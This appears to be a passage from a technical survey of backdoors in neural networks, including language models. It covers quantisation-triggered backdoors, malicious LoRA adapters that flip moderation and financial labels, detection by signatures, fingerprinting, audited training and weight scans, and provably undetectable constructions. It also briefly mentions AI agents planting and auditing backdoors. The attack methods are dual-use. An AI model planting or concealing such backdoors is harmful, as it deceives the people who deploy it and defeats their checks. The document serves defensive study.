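where s is the size of the steps. Every weight between ŵ − s/2 and ŵ + s/2 becomes ŵ, so many different full-precision models turn into the same quantised one. An attacker can first train a malicious model and calculate this interval for each of its weights. The attacker then trains the model to behave well, moving any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest edge. The released model behaves well at full precision, and quantisation restores the malicious one. With this method, Dardini and colleagues made translation models swap words for friend and enemy in up to 85.02 percent of cases after quantisation, while they measured no such errors before it.

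In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) trained models with backdoors that stayed hidden until someone compressed the model. A ResNet-18 that reads traffic signs was 98.5 percent accurate before quantisation to 8 bits and 98.3 percent accurate after it. The trigger had no visible effect before quantisation, but succeeded 99.9 percent of the time afterwards. To make the released model look more normal, the researchers trained it to have nearly the same decision boundary as a clean one.

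Later that year, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, showed that quantisation could also change a network's answer on one chosen image that contained no trigger. They attacked a VGG16 network ten times, targeting a different CIFAR-10 image each time. The network classified all ten images correctly at 32 bits but gave them the attacker's label at 8 bits. Average accuracy was 85.6 percent at both precisions. The attack was less reliable on other networks, and on MobileNetV2 it succeeded only once in ten attempts at 8 bits.

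Fine-tuning the whole network on clean data removed the effects that Hong and colleagues planted, but in *Poison-then-Hide* it makes the backdoor appear. An owner therefore can't rely on fine-tuning as a general remedy.

Researchers have since extended these attacks to language models that produce text. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested three existing attacks on four such models. In the most extreme case, Gemma 2 2B refused 0.45 percent of harmless requests at full precision and 100 percent after quantisation. Their defence compares what each layer of the two versions computes from the same input, then adds a correction that restores the full-precision result where the versions differ most. It lowered the refusal rate to 0.22 percent without using any examples of the attack. The defence relies on the full-precision model behaving well, so it would not remove a backdoor already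 active in that model.

### An adapter that waits for quantisation

In the attacks above, the attacker supplies the whole model. Li, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (November 2026) that the attacker needs to supply only a small add-on. The add-on is a LoRA adapter, a compact set of extra weights attached to a language model to specialise it for a task. The owner gets the language model from a trusted source and quantises it with ordinary software.

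Because that model is public, the attacker can quantise a copy and see how each weight will change. The attacker then trains the adapter on the same examples with both versions. The adapter must answer correctly except when the model is quantised and the input is of one particular kind, in which case it must give a chosen wrong answer. Since the examples are identical, the adapter can do this only by responding to the changes from rounding. The attacker trains with five quantisation methods and randomly varied rounding errors to prepare the adapter for settings that can't be predicted.

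The table shows how often the adapter gave the attacker's answer on the targeted inputs.

| Task and change of answer | Full precision | Five 4-bit settings used in training | Nine other 4-bit settings | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation: "unsafe" to "safe" | 7.33% | 47.67–94.00% | 24.67–94.33% | 12.20% |
| Financial news and comment: "negative" to "neutral" | 1.33% | 94.33–100% | 39.00–99.67% | 15.67% |
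| Choice of software function: right one to another | 0% | 88.00–97.60% | 32.80–96.00% | 12.05% |

At full precision, the financial adapter scored 95.66 on the other inputs and an honest adapter scored 95.58, on a scale to 100 that combines precision and recall. Simple statistics of the financial adapter's weights were also almost unchanged, though methods that detect attacks from weights alone can use more than these statistics.

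An ordinary labelled test of the quantised model would expose this attack if it included the targeted inputs. In the financial task, almost every negative text would get the wrong label, which would be obvious from per-class accuracy. The attack works only if the owner tests the adapter before quantisation and not afterwards.

Li and colleagues propose a paired audit that runs the adapter on the same labelled examples before and after quantisation. It uses a group of 60 examples for each correct answer and counts those the model gets right before quantisation but wrong after it. The owner rejects the adapter if the share of such examples in any group exceeds a limit, which was 12.5 percent for moderation and 50 percent for the other two tasks. Across the five quantisation methods used in training, the audit caught the malicious adapters in 99 to 100 percent of trials and rejected honest ones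 in at most 4 percent. With limits this high, the audit suits attacks on a whole class but would not catch a change to the answer on a single input, such as those that Hong and colleagues planted in VGG16.

The owner also has to run the audit with the exact settings planned for use. Li and colleagues trained a simpler malicious adapter with only one 4-bit method. On the software task, it chose the attacker's function 95.2 percent of the time with that method, but at most 1.6 percent with the other four.

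## Checking a model against a trusted copy or training record

An owner who has a trusted reference can compare the suspect model with it. The reference may be the original model file, a trusted copy that answers queries, a record of the training run, or only a few training examples that an expert has checked. The type of reference determines which attack routes the comparison can cover.

### Hashes and signatures

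A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and the function is designed to stop anyone from constructing a second file with the same hash. An owner who kept the hash of a trusted file can detect any edit to the stored weights, even the six-weight backdoor that GPT-6 Astra planted in a digit classifier. The check uses no test inputs, so it works however rare the backdoor's trigger is.

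Someone who can replace a model on a website can usually replace the hash printed beside it too. To prevent this, the model's producer can sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify this digital signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for these signatures. A model usually consists of several files, such as weights, settings and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens. An OMS signature covers a list of every file's hash, so nobody can swap a single file unnoticed.

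According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a valid signature guarantees that nobody changed the files between signing and verification. Checking the signature therefore detects direct edits to a stored or downloaded model, including edits by the site that distributes it, but not earlier tampering. If someone poisons the training data or alters the training code, the producer signs a compromised model and the signature is still valid. Google (2025) therefore makes its own guarantee conditional on a trustworthy training infrastructure. An insider could also edit the weights after training but before publication, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and adding a second signature at publication.

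The coalition recommends verifying the signature just before the program loads the model into memory. A Rowhammer attack flips a bit in memory after that check and leaves the file intact. To catch it, the owner would have to hash the weights in memory while the model is running and the bit is still flipped.

A signature also identifies only the signer, so users need a list of signers they trust. Otherwise, an attacker could republish an altered model under a similar name and sign it with their own key. Fine-tuning or quantising a model creates new files, which need a new signature from whoever made them. An owner who quantises a signed model can repeat the conversion and check that the hashes match, but a backdoor designed to appear after quantisation would pass this check.

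The coalition's scheme also allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a benchmark. After a boundary shift, such a claim can still be true without protecting the user.

### Comparing answers one by one

A company that rents a server from a cloud provider often can't inspect the model file the server is using. He, Zhang and Lee (2018) point out in *VerIDeep* that a dishonest provider could report the original file's hash while serving a different model. But the company can still send the same inputs to the hosted model and to its own trusted copy and compare the outputs.

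Suppose the trusted copy and the hosted model each classify 10,000 labelled test inputs. On 30 of them only the trusted copy is right, and on 28 only the hosted model is right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | (28 − 30) / 10,000 | −0.02 percentage points |
| Disagreement rate | (28 + 30) / 10,000 | 0.58%, or more if the models also gave different wrong answers |
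| Paired test | Probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 28 if both directions are equally likely | About 0.90 |

The paired test, known as McNemar's test, ignores the inputs that both models got right or both got wrong. It checks whether the other 58 split more unevenly between the models than fair coin tosses plausibly would. Chance could easily produce a split of 30 to 28, so the test gives no evidence that the models differ in accuracy. The result would reach the usual 5 percent threshold if about 37 of the 58 changes were for the worse, a net loss of 0.16 percentage points.

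But the paired test doesn't check whether the models are the same. If the provider is supposed to be running an exact copy, 58 different answers are strong evidence that it isn't. They are no cause for suspicion if the hosted model is a retrained version, because models from untampered training runs often give different answers on several percent of inputs.

Even exact copies can occasionally give different answers. Su and colleagues explain that different chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. This can change an answer only when the top two classes have almost equal scores. The company can look up the trusted copy's scores for the 58 inputs. If the copy scored one class far above the others and the hosted model returned a different class, rounding is not a plausible explanation. The company should also check which classes the new answers fall into, since a backdoor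 or false labels may push most of them into one class.

Comparing the model's outputs with a trusted copy's on the same inputs can reveal direct edits, memory faults and changes from quantisation, provided they alter the output for at least one of those inputs. It will normally miss a backdoor or an attack on a single input. To detect data poisoning, the trusted copy would have to be trained on clean data, and natural variation between training runs could then hide the attack.

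### Choosing inputs that react to small changes

The company can improve its chances by sending inputs whose answers are easily disturbed. In the spam filter, raising the weight on links by 0.01 adds 0.01 to an email's score for each link, so an email with many links reacts more than one with few. He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), turned this idea into a search for the input

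v = the x that maximises ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖².

Here f(W, x) is the list of the model's outputs, and W is the set of weights being checked. In the experiments, W was the last layer. The expression adds up the squares of the rates at which each output changes with each weight. The search starts from an ordinary image and stays close to it so that the result doesn't look like a test.

One such input is not always enough, because if a neuron outputs zero on it, small changes to the weights leading out of that neuron don't affect the answer. The method therefore generates many candidates and repeatedly adds the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In an example in *VerIDeep*, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

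The owner checks whether the provider has changed the model by comparing the returned labels with those of the original. A single differing label counts as a detection. He, Zhang and Lee measured how often this test missed four kinds of change.

| Change to the model | Missed with 1 sensitive input | Missed with 3 | Sensitive inputs needed for a 0.01% miss rate | Ordinary images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
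| Backdoor in a face classifier | 5.93% | 0.00% | 3 | 38 |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.01% | 3 | 166 |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.00% | 3 | 155 |
| Compression from 32 to 8 bits | 48.93% | 4.72% | 25 | 252 |

The last column shows that these changes noticeably affected ordinary images. If a set of 38 random images misses the backdoor only once in 10,000 attempts, the backdoor must have changed the model's answer on about 21 percent of ordinary images. The same calculation gives 4 to 6 percent for the other three. OneFlip lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by an average of only one image in 10,000. The 2019 results therefore don't show how well the method would detect a carefully hidden edit.

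A large change in a score changes the label only if the input is close enough to the boundary, so later methods target the boundary more directly. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) places inputs where the regions of several classes meet. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for places where the scores change quickly around the boundary. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to large language models.

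*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on 270 modified image classifiers. The modifications included backdoors, bit flips, fine-tuning and two kinds of compression.

| Method | How it chooses inputs | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | At random | 7.1% |
| Sensitive samples | Outputs react strongly to changes in the last layer's weights | 13.0% |
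| MiSentry | Answers differ between the original and a collection of altered copies | 20.8% |
| PublicCheck | A generative model alters an image until its label changes | 29.4% |
| IBSF | Several classes meet nearby | 45.8% |
| SDBF | The boundary nearby is steep | 49.4% |

If every modified model reacted at the average rate, ten ordinary inputs would miss the change 48 percent of the time and ten SDBF inputs about 0.1 percent of the time. But some modified models may react far less than average, and a careful attacker would try to produce one of these. Hoque and colleagues also found that a dishonest provider can often recognise these test inputs and answer them with the original model.

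These methods cover the same attack routes as ordinary paired comparison: edits to a hosted model, memory faults and unannounced compression. They can't detect poisoning or any other tampering that was already in the trusted original. The stealth attacks of Tyukin and colleagues would be hard to detect, because the neuron they add outputs zero on almost every input. If the attacker overwrites an existing neuron, a sensitive input might reveal that the old neuron is gone, but only if its absence changes the label.

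He, Zhang and Lee say their method can never raise a false alarm, because an unchanged model always gives the same answers. Differences in rounding between chips weaken this guarantee, particularly for inputs placed close to a boundary. The owner must also generate new inputs after every legitimate update, since the test can't distinguish an update from an attack.

### Rerunning part of the training

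When a company pays a provider to train a model, no trusted copy of the result exists. Retraining the whole model to check it would defeat the purpose of paying someone else, so OVIG, the verification system of Su and colleagues, reruns only randomly chosen parts of the training.

1. The owner publishes the starting model, the data and the complete training procedure, including the order of the examples and the random seeds. The owner also publishes a tolerance for differences due to rounding.
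2. The provider trains the model and saves its weights at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps, with anything else needed to resume training from there.
3. The provider posts hashes that cover the saved weights and the final model on a blockchain, a shared public record. This prevents it from changing them later.
4. Only then does a random draw select the intervals to audit.
5. For each selected interval, every member of an audit committee loads the weights saved at the start and reruns the training steps up to the end.
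6. Each member computes two gradients on the same batch of examples, one from their own final weights and one from the provider's. The member accepts the interval if the differences are within the tolerance.

To set the tolerance, the owner or a third party runs honest training on different chips, records the largest differences and multiplies them by a safety factor of three. The comparison uses 23 percentiles of the absolute and relative differences, and every percentile must fall within the tolerance, because a single overall distance could hide a large deviation in a few weights.

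Su and colleagues tested four shortcuts that a provider might take: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision and altering the input data. They tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals, using four models and several interval lengths. OVIG rejected every altered interval and accepted every honest one. It also blocked every attempt at the targeted attack described earlier. When the committee instead compared final weights by a single distance, as an earlier method does, the attack changed 11 percent of the chosen answers for BERT and all of them for Qwen3-4B and ResNet-152 with intervals of 2,000 steps.

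These detection rates apply only to audited intervals. If the committee audits 5 percent of them, it has a 5 percent chance of finding tampering confined to one interval. If the benchmark run described earlier were divided into 100 intervals, the provider altered ten, and the committee audited five, the committee would catch the provider about 42 percent of the time.

OVIG compensates for this by requiring a deposit that the provider loses if any audited interval fails. This works well against a provider who cuts corners to save money, but less well against one who wants to plant an error, because the deposit has to grow with the value of the attack. With a 5 percent chance of detection and the paper's assumed false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the deposit plus the fee must be at least 21 times what the attack is worth to the provider.

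In a million-step run that trained 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, having a five-member committee audit 5 percent of the intervals added 14.3 percent to the computation, not counting the computation needed to set the tolerance. Each member reran 5 percent of the steps, so together they repeated a quarter of the training, which implies that rerunning a step took roughly half as long as the original. Saving the weights every 2,000 steps took about 46 gibibytes, compared with about 91 tebibytes for saving them at every step.

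False alarms were rare when the tolerance came from similar training. In the worst case, a tolerance set on one data set rejected 1.1 percent of honest intervals on another. At that rate, an honest provider would have about a 24 percent chance of losing the deposit in an audit of 25 intervals, so an owner should set the tolerance again for new data.

The system also requires most committee members and whoever sets the tolerance to be honest. The provider must be unable to predict the random draw and must keep the saved weights available. The committee needs to see the training data, so the system can't be used with confidential data unless committee members are allowed to read it. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimizer's state, the running totals that some training algorithms use to adjust their steps.

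OVIG covers tampering by the provider during training, including secret changes to the data or code. It doesn't cover data that was poisoned before the owner published it, because the provider and the committee would both train on the same poisoned data and get matching results. If the provider edits the trained weights before posting the hashes, the edit appears as a mismatch in the last interval, so an owner should ideally have that interval audited every time. The protocol always checks that weights the training was supposed to leave unchanged match those in the starting model.

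### Starting from 22 checked examples

To detect poisoned data, it helps to have some training examples already known to be clean or poisoned. Earlier defences typically needed 100 to 10,000 examples verified as clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 examples for CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. The poisons help show where the attack is, since clean examples show only what normal data looks like.

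SAGE first trains a network on a separate collection of images, CIFAR-100, to give images of the same class similar latent representations. It then compares each unchecked training image with the 22 checked ones and computes

poison score = Σ e^(τ × similarity) × g / Σ e^(τ × similarity).

Both sums run over the checked images, g is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 20 clean examples is therefore removed only if the two poisons have an average weight at least ten times that of a clean example. No part of the network learns from the 22 images, which avoids fitting a model to so few examples.

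Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks that leave every label correct. Four plant backdoors, and the other three target a single image. Of those three, Feature Collision is the method from *Poison Frogs!*, Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target's latent representation with poisons, and Gradient Matching uses poisons designed so that their gradients push the weights in the direction the attacker wants.

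| Attack | Success without a defence | Success after SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 15–35% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient Matching | 75–100% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus (backdoor) | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked Oddities (three backdoors) | 89.7–93.8% | 27.2–46.2% |

Against the first three attacks, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons. It removed 769 to 995 images, or at most 2 percent of the training set, and between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. EPIC, an earlier defence that needs no checked examples, removed between about 9,200 and 20,200 images. Each single-target setting had 20 trials, so an attack with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent could still produce no successes. The backdoor results are weaker, since an attacker whose trigger works 46 percent of the time can try again.

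With Gradient Matching, accuracy fell by about five percentage points after cleaning. Removing fewer than 1,000 of 50,000 images is unlikely to be the cause, because accuracy fell just as much with another defence that removed only about 200 to 240. This suggests that the undefended networks had some other advantage in training.

Finding the two confirmed poisons may be the hardest part. In the tests on single targets, one image in 100 was poisoned, so an inspector who picked images at random and recognised every poison would need to check about 200 to find two. But Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86 percent of poisons of this kind, which would raise the number to more than 1,400. SAGE is therefore best suited to an investigation that has already uncovered part of an attack. It would help little against Feng and colleagues' backdoor, which needed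 only five poisons, because finding two would leave three to remove.

The clean examples also need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them without regard to class, SAGE removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of a few hundred. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if an inspector mistakes a poison for a clean image, or if an attacker makes the poisons unlike one another. Dissimilar poisons would undermine the method's central assumption that confirmed poisons resemble the other poisons.

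## Checking a model with no trusted copy

Someone who downloads a model from a public site or buys one from a small supplier often has no trusted copy to compare it with. They must use the weights and perhaps a few hundred clean examples to decide whether somebody has moved the decision boundary.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA studied this problem for several years in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Trigger inversion works backward from a model to find a trigger that would activate its backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably more successful, especially on larger models, but it takes far more computation.

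### Searching for a pattern that changes every answer

In a model with a backdoor, a single pattern can carry images from every class across the boundary into the target class. The target class should therefore be unusually easy to reach. Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, tests this for each class c by searching for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

average loss(f((1 − m)x + mp), c) + λ‖m‖₁

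over a set of clean images x. The first term rewards the answer c, and the second keeps the mask small. Suppose that nine classes need masks of 40 to 60 pixels and the tenth needs only 10. If the typical mask differs from the median by 5 pixels, the small one gets an outlier score of about 5. Neural Cleanse flags any class that scores above 2.

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) compared Neural Cleanse with later detectors on backdoored image classifiers. The triggers were a small patch (BadNets), a faint pattern over the whole image (Blend) and a slight warp of the image (WaNet). The attacker had poisoned 20 percent of the training data. The table shows how often each detector ranked the target class first or in the top three.

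| Detector | What it looks for | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small pattern that leads to one class | 35.1% | 43.2% |
| K-Arm | The same, with a more efficient search across classes | 79.6% | 88.2% |
| MM-BD | A class whose score can exceed the others by an unusual amount | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| LoRAcle | A class the model can move toward with little change to its weights | 86.7% | 94.3% |

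Arazzi and Nocera's method, LoRAcle, trains a small LoRA adapter toward each class, then measures the size of the change and how closely it aligns with the existing weights. If the model already contains a shortcut to a class, a small, well-aligned change should be enough to steer the model toward that class.

These rates are for models known to have a backdoor, where the detector only has to identify the target. A buyer first needs to know whether the model has a backdoor. LoRAcle returned a confident target for 12 of 48 clean models (25 percent). This false positive rate was 41.7 percent for models with ten classes and 8.3 percent for those with more.

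Poisoning 20 percent of the data also makes a backdoor relatively easy to find. With 1 percent poisoned, LoRAcle's shortlist of about three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes included the target only 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a random shortlist of the same length. Feng and colleagues' backdoor needed a hundred times fewer poisoned images than the 1 percent case.

### Where clean models look more suspicious

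Narcissus, a backdoor attack that leaves all labels correct, was harder to detect even when the attack succeeded almost every time. On four CIFAR-10 networks with this backdoor, MM-BD and LoRAcle each ranked the target class first for one network, and K-Arm never did. Neural Cleanse failed on both networks it was tried on.

Arazzi and Nocera then built three detectors that make no assumption about the type of attack.

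1. The first ranked classes by the size of the smallest trigger it could reconstruct. Every class had a trigger of about 30 to 50 pixels out of 1,024 that worked on about 96 percent of images. The true target ranked only sixth of ten on one network and ninth on another.
2. The second looked for a class whose adapter lined up with the weights unusually well or unusually badly. It put the target in the top three but never first. Across all the attacks tested, clean models scored higher on average than models with backdoors. One clean model had an outlier of 2.08 by chance, while the Narcissus targets scored only 0.8 to 1.4.
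3. The third checked whether the signal stayed the same when LoRAcle used different synthetic images. For one network, the target's score was −1.02, 0.74 and −0.57 in three versions of the test, which nearly cancel out. A clean model kept an average outlier of about 1.5.

In this experiment, a threshold low enough to catch the backdoor would also flag clean models. The experiment covered only one attack and four networks, so it can't show how often such detectors fail in general.

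One reason, judging by the first result, may be that a small trigger is weak evidence of tampering, since the nine classes the attacker hadn't targeted also had small triggers. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". They can arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit natural trojans too, so an alarm about one may still be useful.

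### Searching for words

A trigger for a language model may be a word, so a detector can try every token in the vocabulary. *TokenScanner* (2026) does this for LoRA adapters that customise image generators. It detected 96.55 percent of backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95 percent of clean ones. The true trigger was among its top five candidates 99.4 percent of the time.

How useful an alarm is depends on how common backdoors are. If 100 of 10,000 adapters on a public site had backdoors, these rates would produce about 97 correct alarms and 1,084 false ones. Only about one in 12 flagged adapters would have a backdoor, so the site would need a second test, such as trying the suggested triggers.

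An exhaustive search becomes impractical when the trigger is a phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner instead tries to recover poisoned training examples from the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it extracts memorised text, looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. In tests on six models trained to write insecure code when a trigger was present, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

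This approach depends on the model producing relevant text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one concerned the backdoor.

A search may succeed without finding the exact trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour. A search therefore has more chances to find the backdoor, but blocking one discovered word may not disable it.

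False alarms can make a scanner useless even if it misses no backdoors. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that labels models as backdoored, suspicious or clean. Of eight models, it correctly identified all three with backdoors but marked all five clean ones as suspicious, so a buyer who rejected every model not labeled clean would have had none left to use.

### Inspecting weights and internal activity

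Weight analysis often needs a collection of other models. One version trains a second classifier on the weights of many models, some with backdoors and some without. PEFTGuard, for example, was trained on thousands of labelled examples to check adapters. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models when a reference collection was available. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect statistically. Methods developed for image models also often failed on language models and needed substantial rework.

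A detector can also mistake an unfamiliar training method for tampering. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a statistic whose threshold comes from clean models trained in one particular way. Two of six clean models exceeded the threshold because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Putting the weight changes on a common scale removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor tested. But with only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate after rescaling could plausibly be as high as 39 percent.

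Other methods monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests in which simple linear classifiers used this activity to detect when a backdoor was about to take effect. Their score for separating these cases from ordinary ones was above 99 percent, on a scale where guessing gives 50. Such monitoring can protect a model in use, but it doesn't show a buyer beforehand whether the model contains an inactive backdoor. The paper also warns that an attacker who knows about the monitor may be able to train a backdoor that evades it.

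### An AI agent as the auditor

The TrojanMaxxing experiments produced the most encouraging result for weight inspection. After using AI agents to plant backdoors in vision-language models, Dabholkar and colleagues asked an agent to audit the models' weights. The agent could read the weights but couldn't run the model, and it had no clean copy, sample inputs or images with the trigger. It had to classify each model as edited, unedited or undetermined. It flagged every model with a backdoor and classified every clean one as unedited.

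Its notes mention three kinds of evidence. A few layers had weights of unusual size, while neighbouring layers looked normal. Some edited weights carried a signal through parts of the network that were otherwise inactive. Near the output, other weights made a particular word, such as "Safe", more likely and its opposite less likely.

The attack produced only seven edited models, and Dabholkar and colleagues don't report how many clean models were in the audit. Agents made all the backdoors the same way, by writing compact edits directly into the weights. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may be spread across many more weights, and the researchers didn't test the auditor on one. They also didn't ask the attacking agents to hide their edits from this kind of audit. The auditor's question was also broader than whether a model had a backdoor, since people use the same editing technique to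 improve models.

### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Attackers and detector designers have repeatedly adapted to each other, which leaves open whether a good enough detector could catch every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that no detector can, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

Their definition of "undetectable" can be put as a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives an examiner either an honestly trained model or one with a backdoor. The examiner knows how the attack works but not its secret key, and has to guess which model it is. The examiner's advantage is

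|share of backdoored models flagged − share of honest models flagged|.

A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and guessing has an advantage of 0. TokenScanner's figures correspond to 0.86. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient detector becomes negligible as the models grow. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and its advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by every fixed power of that size.

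The guarantee depends on what the examiner can see. The weaker version covers an examiner who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The digital-signature backdoor described earlier meets it if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. An examiner with the weights, however, might recognise the part of the network that checks signatures.

The stronger version gives the examiner all the weights, as a buyer of a downloaded model would have. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve it for a simple kind of network that computes

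answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Honest training draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a pattern tied to a secret vector. Adding this vector to any input reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the model's answer.

Telling these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of problem. A second construction, for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

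In both constructions, the attacker follows the training algorithm exactly and tampers only with its random numbers. Rerunning the training with the attacker's numbers would therefore reproduce the backdoor. OVIG prevents this tampering by having the owner fix the random seeds in advance. With the cosine backdoor, but not the signature version, anyone who sees the same input before and after activation can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

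### Hiding a backdoor in a pre-trained network

The networks in these constructions are much simpler than the ones people usually download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to pre-trained convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attack edits the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer.

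The attacker picks a secret direction s in which only about √d of the layer's d input numbers are non-zero. A program designs a faint trigger that pushes an image's latent representation along s. For some neurons in each edited layer, the attacker then replaces the weights w with

w + η + ξs.

Here η is random noise added to every weight, and ξ is a random number that sets the strength of the hidden signal. Ordinary images should have almost no component along s, so the last term hardly affects them. When the trigger is present, this term passes the signal from layer to layer until it reaches the target class.

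The proof requires the noise. Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a reference model whose weights are w + η. They prove that, under certain conditions, the noise leaves almost all answers unchanged, so the reference model has no backdoor. Telling the two models apart then means deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along one unknown direction with few non-zero coordinates. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this in the relevant range, partly because it would also solve hard cases of the planted clique problem. The guarantee is weaker than the 2022 one because it doesn't specify how fast the examiner's advantage approaches zero.

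The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Data set and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| House numbers, small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
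| House numbers, vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Neural Cleanse and two later trigger-search methods, FeatureRE and UNICORN, had an average advantage of only 0.12 against this attack. On some of these networks, an examiner with labelled images would do better by measuring accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reference model has an accuracy of 86.8 percent and the backdoored one averages 78.3 percent, so this test could usually tell them apart. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers become ever wider, but its guarantee doesn't extend to this network. The attack changes test scores much less on the vision transformers.

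The choice of reference model also limits what the theorem means for a buyer. It proves that an examiner can't tell a backdoored model from a clean model with added noise, but not that the examiner can't detect the noise. A cautious website could reject any model whose last layers seem to contain such noise. Choudhary and colleagues would count some of these rejections as false alarms, because a noisy model can be clean. A buyer with other models to choose from might accept those false alarms.

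### Attacks the theorems don't cover

These theorems show only that some backdoors defeat every efficient detector. The constructions also require control over the training randomness or the finished weights, which an attacker who can only poison the data doesn't have.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what such a poisoner can hide. Suppose a hidden rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the attacker plants it by labelling training examples according to that rule. If the trained model follows the rule, the training procedure has learned it from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a working copy. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

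Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attacker and the defender could learn the rule when it depended on one secret position in the text, but they did no better than chance when it was based on a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

The result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which is different from detecting a backdoor. It also assumes the defender has examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor. An owner might collect these after an incident, but a buyer checking a new model has none. The proof doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised for a secret trigger.

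### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor can assume every model has one and try to remove it by fine-tuning on clean data, but this gave mixed results here too. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 20 passes through a clean set equal to 1 percent of the training data. The attack success rate for ResNet-18 on traffic signs fell from 60.8 to 21.9 percent, but on CIFAR-10 the rate stayed at 99 percent or higher for two of the three networks.

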